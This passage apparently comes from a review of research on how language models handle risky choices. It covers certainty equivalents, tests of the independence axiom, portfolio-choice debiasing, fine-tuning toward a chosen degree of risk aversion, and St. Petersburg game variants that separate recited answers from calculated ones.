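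The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A value of 9.49 counts as risk-neutral because the sure payments rise in whole tokens. Three models from other tests in the study, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, hardly varied between repeats, with standard deviations of at most 0.034 tokens. Claude Opus 5 had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, and its certainty equivalent moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure payments together or one at a time. By standard deviation, Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper's text calls it the most stable.

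Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they calculate the expected value more often. A model that always did so would satisfy independence. But several models became more cautious as the stakes grew. When the average value of the gambles rose from $10 to $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5's discount for risk rose from about 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from nothing to about 8%.

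A suitably curved utility function produces greater caution at higher stakes, so such caution doesn't violate independence. Greater caution on behalf of others doesn't violate it either, because who receives the tokens is part of the outcome. Kimi K3, for example, valued the coin flip at 9.60 tokens when it played for itself and at 7.76 when it played for a person. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether a model weights probabilities, because every gamble in the study has even odds.

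Mikaelson and colleagues also attached consequences to the tokens. They told the models that the final number would determine how many extra processors an AI system received, how strongly its developers steered it towards helpful behaviour, or how much money a person got. Of 42 comparisons with the plain version, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those were towards caution. Testing with only hypothetical prizes may therefore underestimate a model's risk aversion. However, the consequences were only stated in the prompt, and the researchers leave open whether the models treated them as real.

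Buchanan and Foster asked each model to pick one of two portfolios by producing a single letter. For models with public weights, they read the model's internal score for each letter, so they didn't need repeated sampling. Many models favoured one letter even when the portfolios were identical. To remove this bias, they asked every question again with the letters swapped and took half the difference between the two results. Any test of independence could use the same method.

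The axiom they call independence is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that adding a clearly worse third portfolio not change the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. Scores on this test ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The low scores aren't evidence of violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom, because that axiom is about mixing options with a chance of something else, and this test only adds another option.

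All twelve models were risk-averse. Buchanan and Foster estimated this with the formula

$$V = \mu - b\,(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the average return, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $b$ the degree of risk aversion, which ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Since $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$ is the average squared return, $V$ is the expected value of $x - bx^2$. The fitted preferences therefore obey independence by assumption. Mean minus variance, which violates it, would make similar predictions for most of these portfolios, because their standard deviations are much larger than their average returns.

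Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two target values of $b$, and its choices closely matched both. A designer who has asked people about their attitude to risk can thus train a model to match it, instead of accepting whatever attitude results from preference training.

### Recited answers and calculated ones

Huang and colleagues used a version of the St. Petersburg game in which the prizes start at 2 dollars instead of 1, and the expected prize is again infinite. At the higher of two sampling temperatures, 26 of the 28 models still named a finite price, and the median was 10 dollars, which looks like human caution.

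Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes the expected prize 21 dollars. At the same temperature, 26 of the 28 models followed the expected value. The shortened game never pays more than the full one, so a model that offers 10 dollars for the full game and 21 for the shortened one offers more for a worse gamble. Neither prospect theory nor any utility function that increases with money allows this.

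The models have probably learned what people say about the famous game but calculate when given a version with a finite answer. Asking them to imagine being human didn't remove the problem. At the lower temperature, it made 23 of 112 response patterns across the variants more human-like and left 73 unchanged. Allais's questions are just as famous, so a model that gives the usual pattern of answers may be repeating its training data, and one that doesn't may have learned that textbooks treat the pattern as a mistake.
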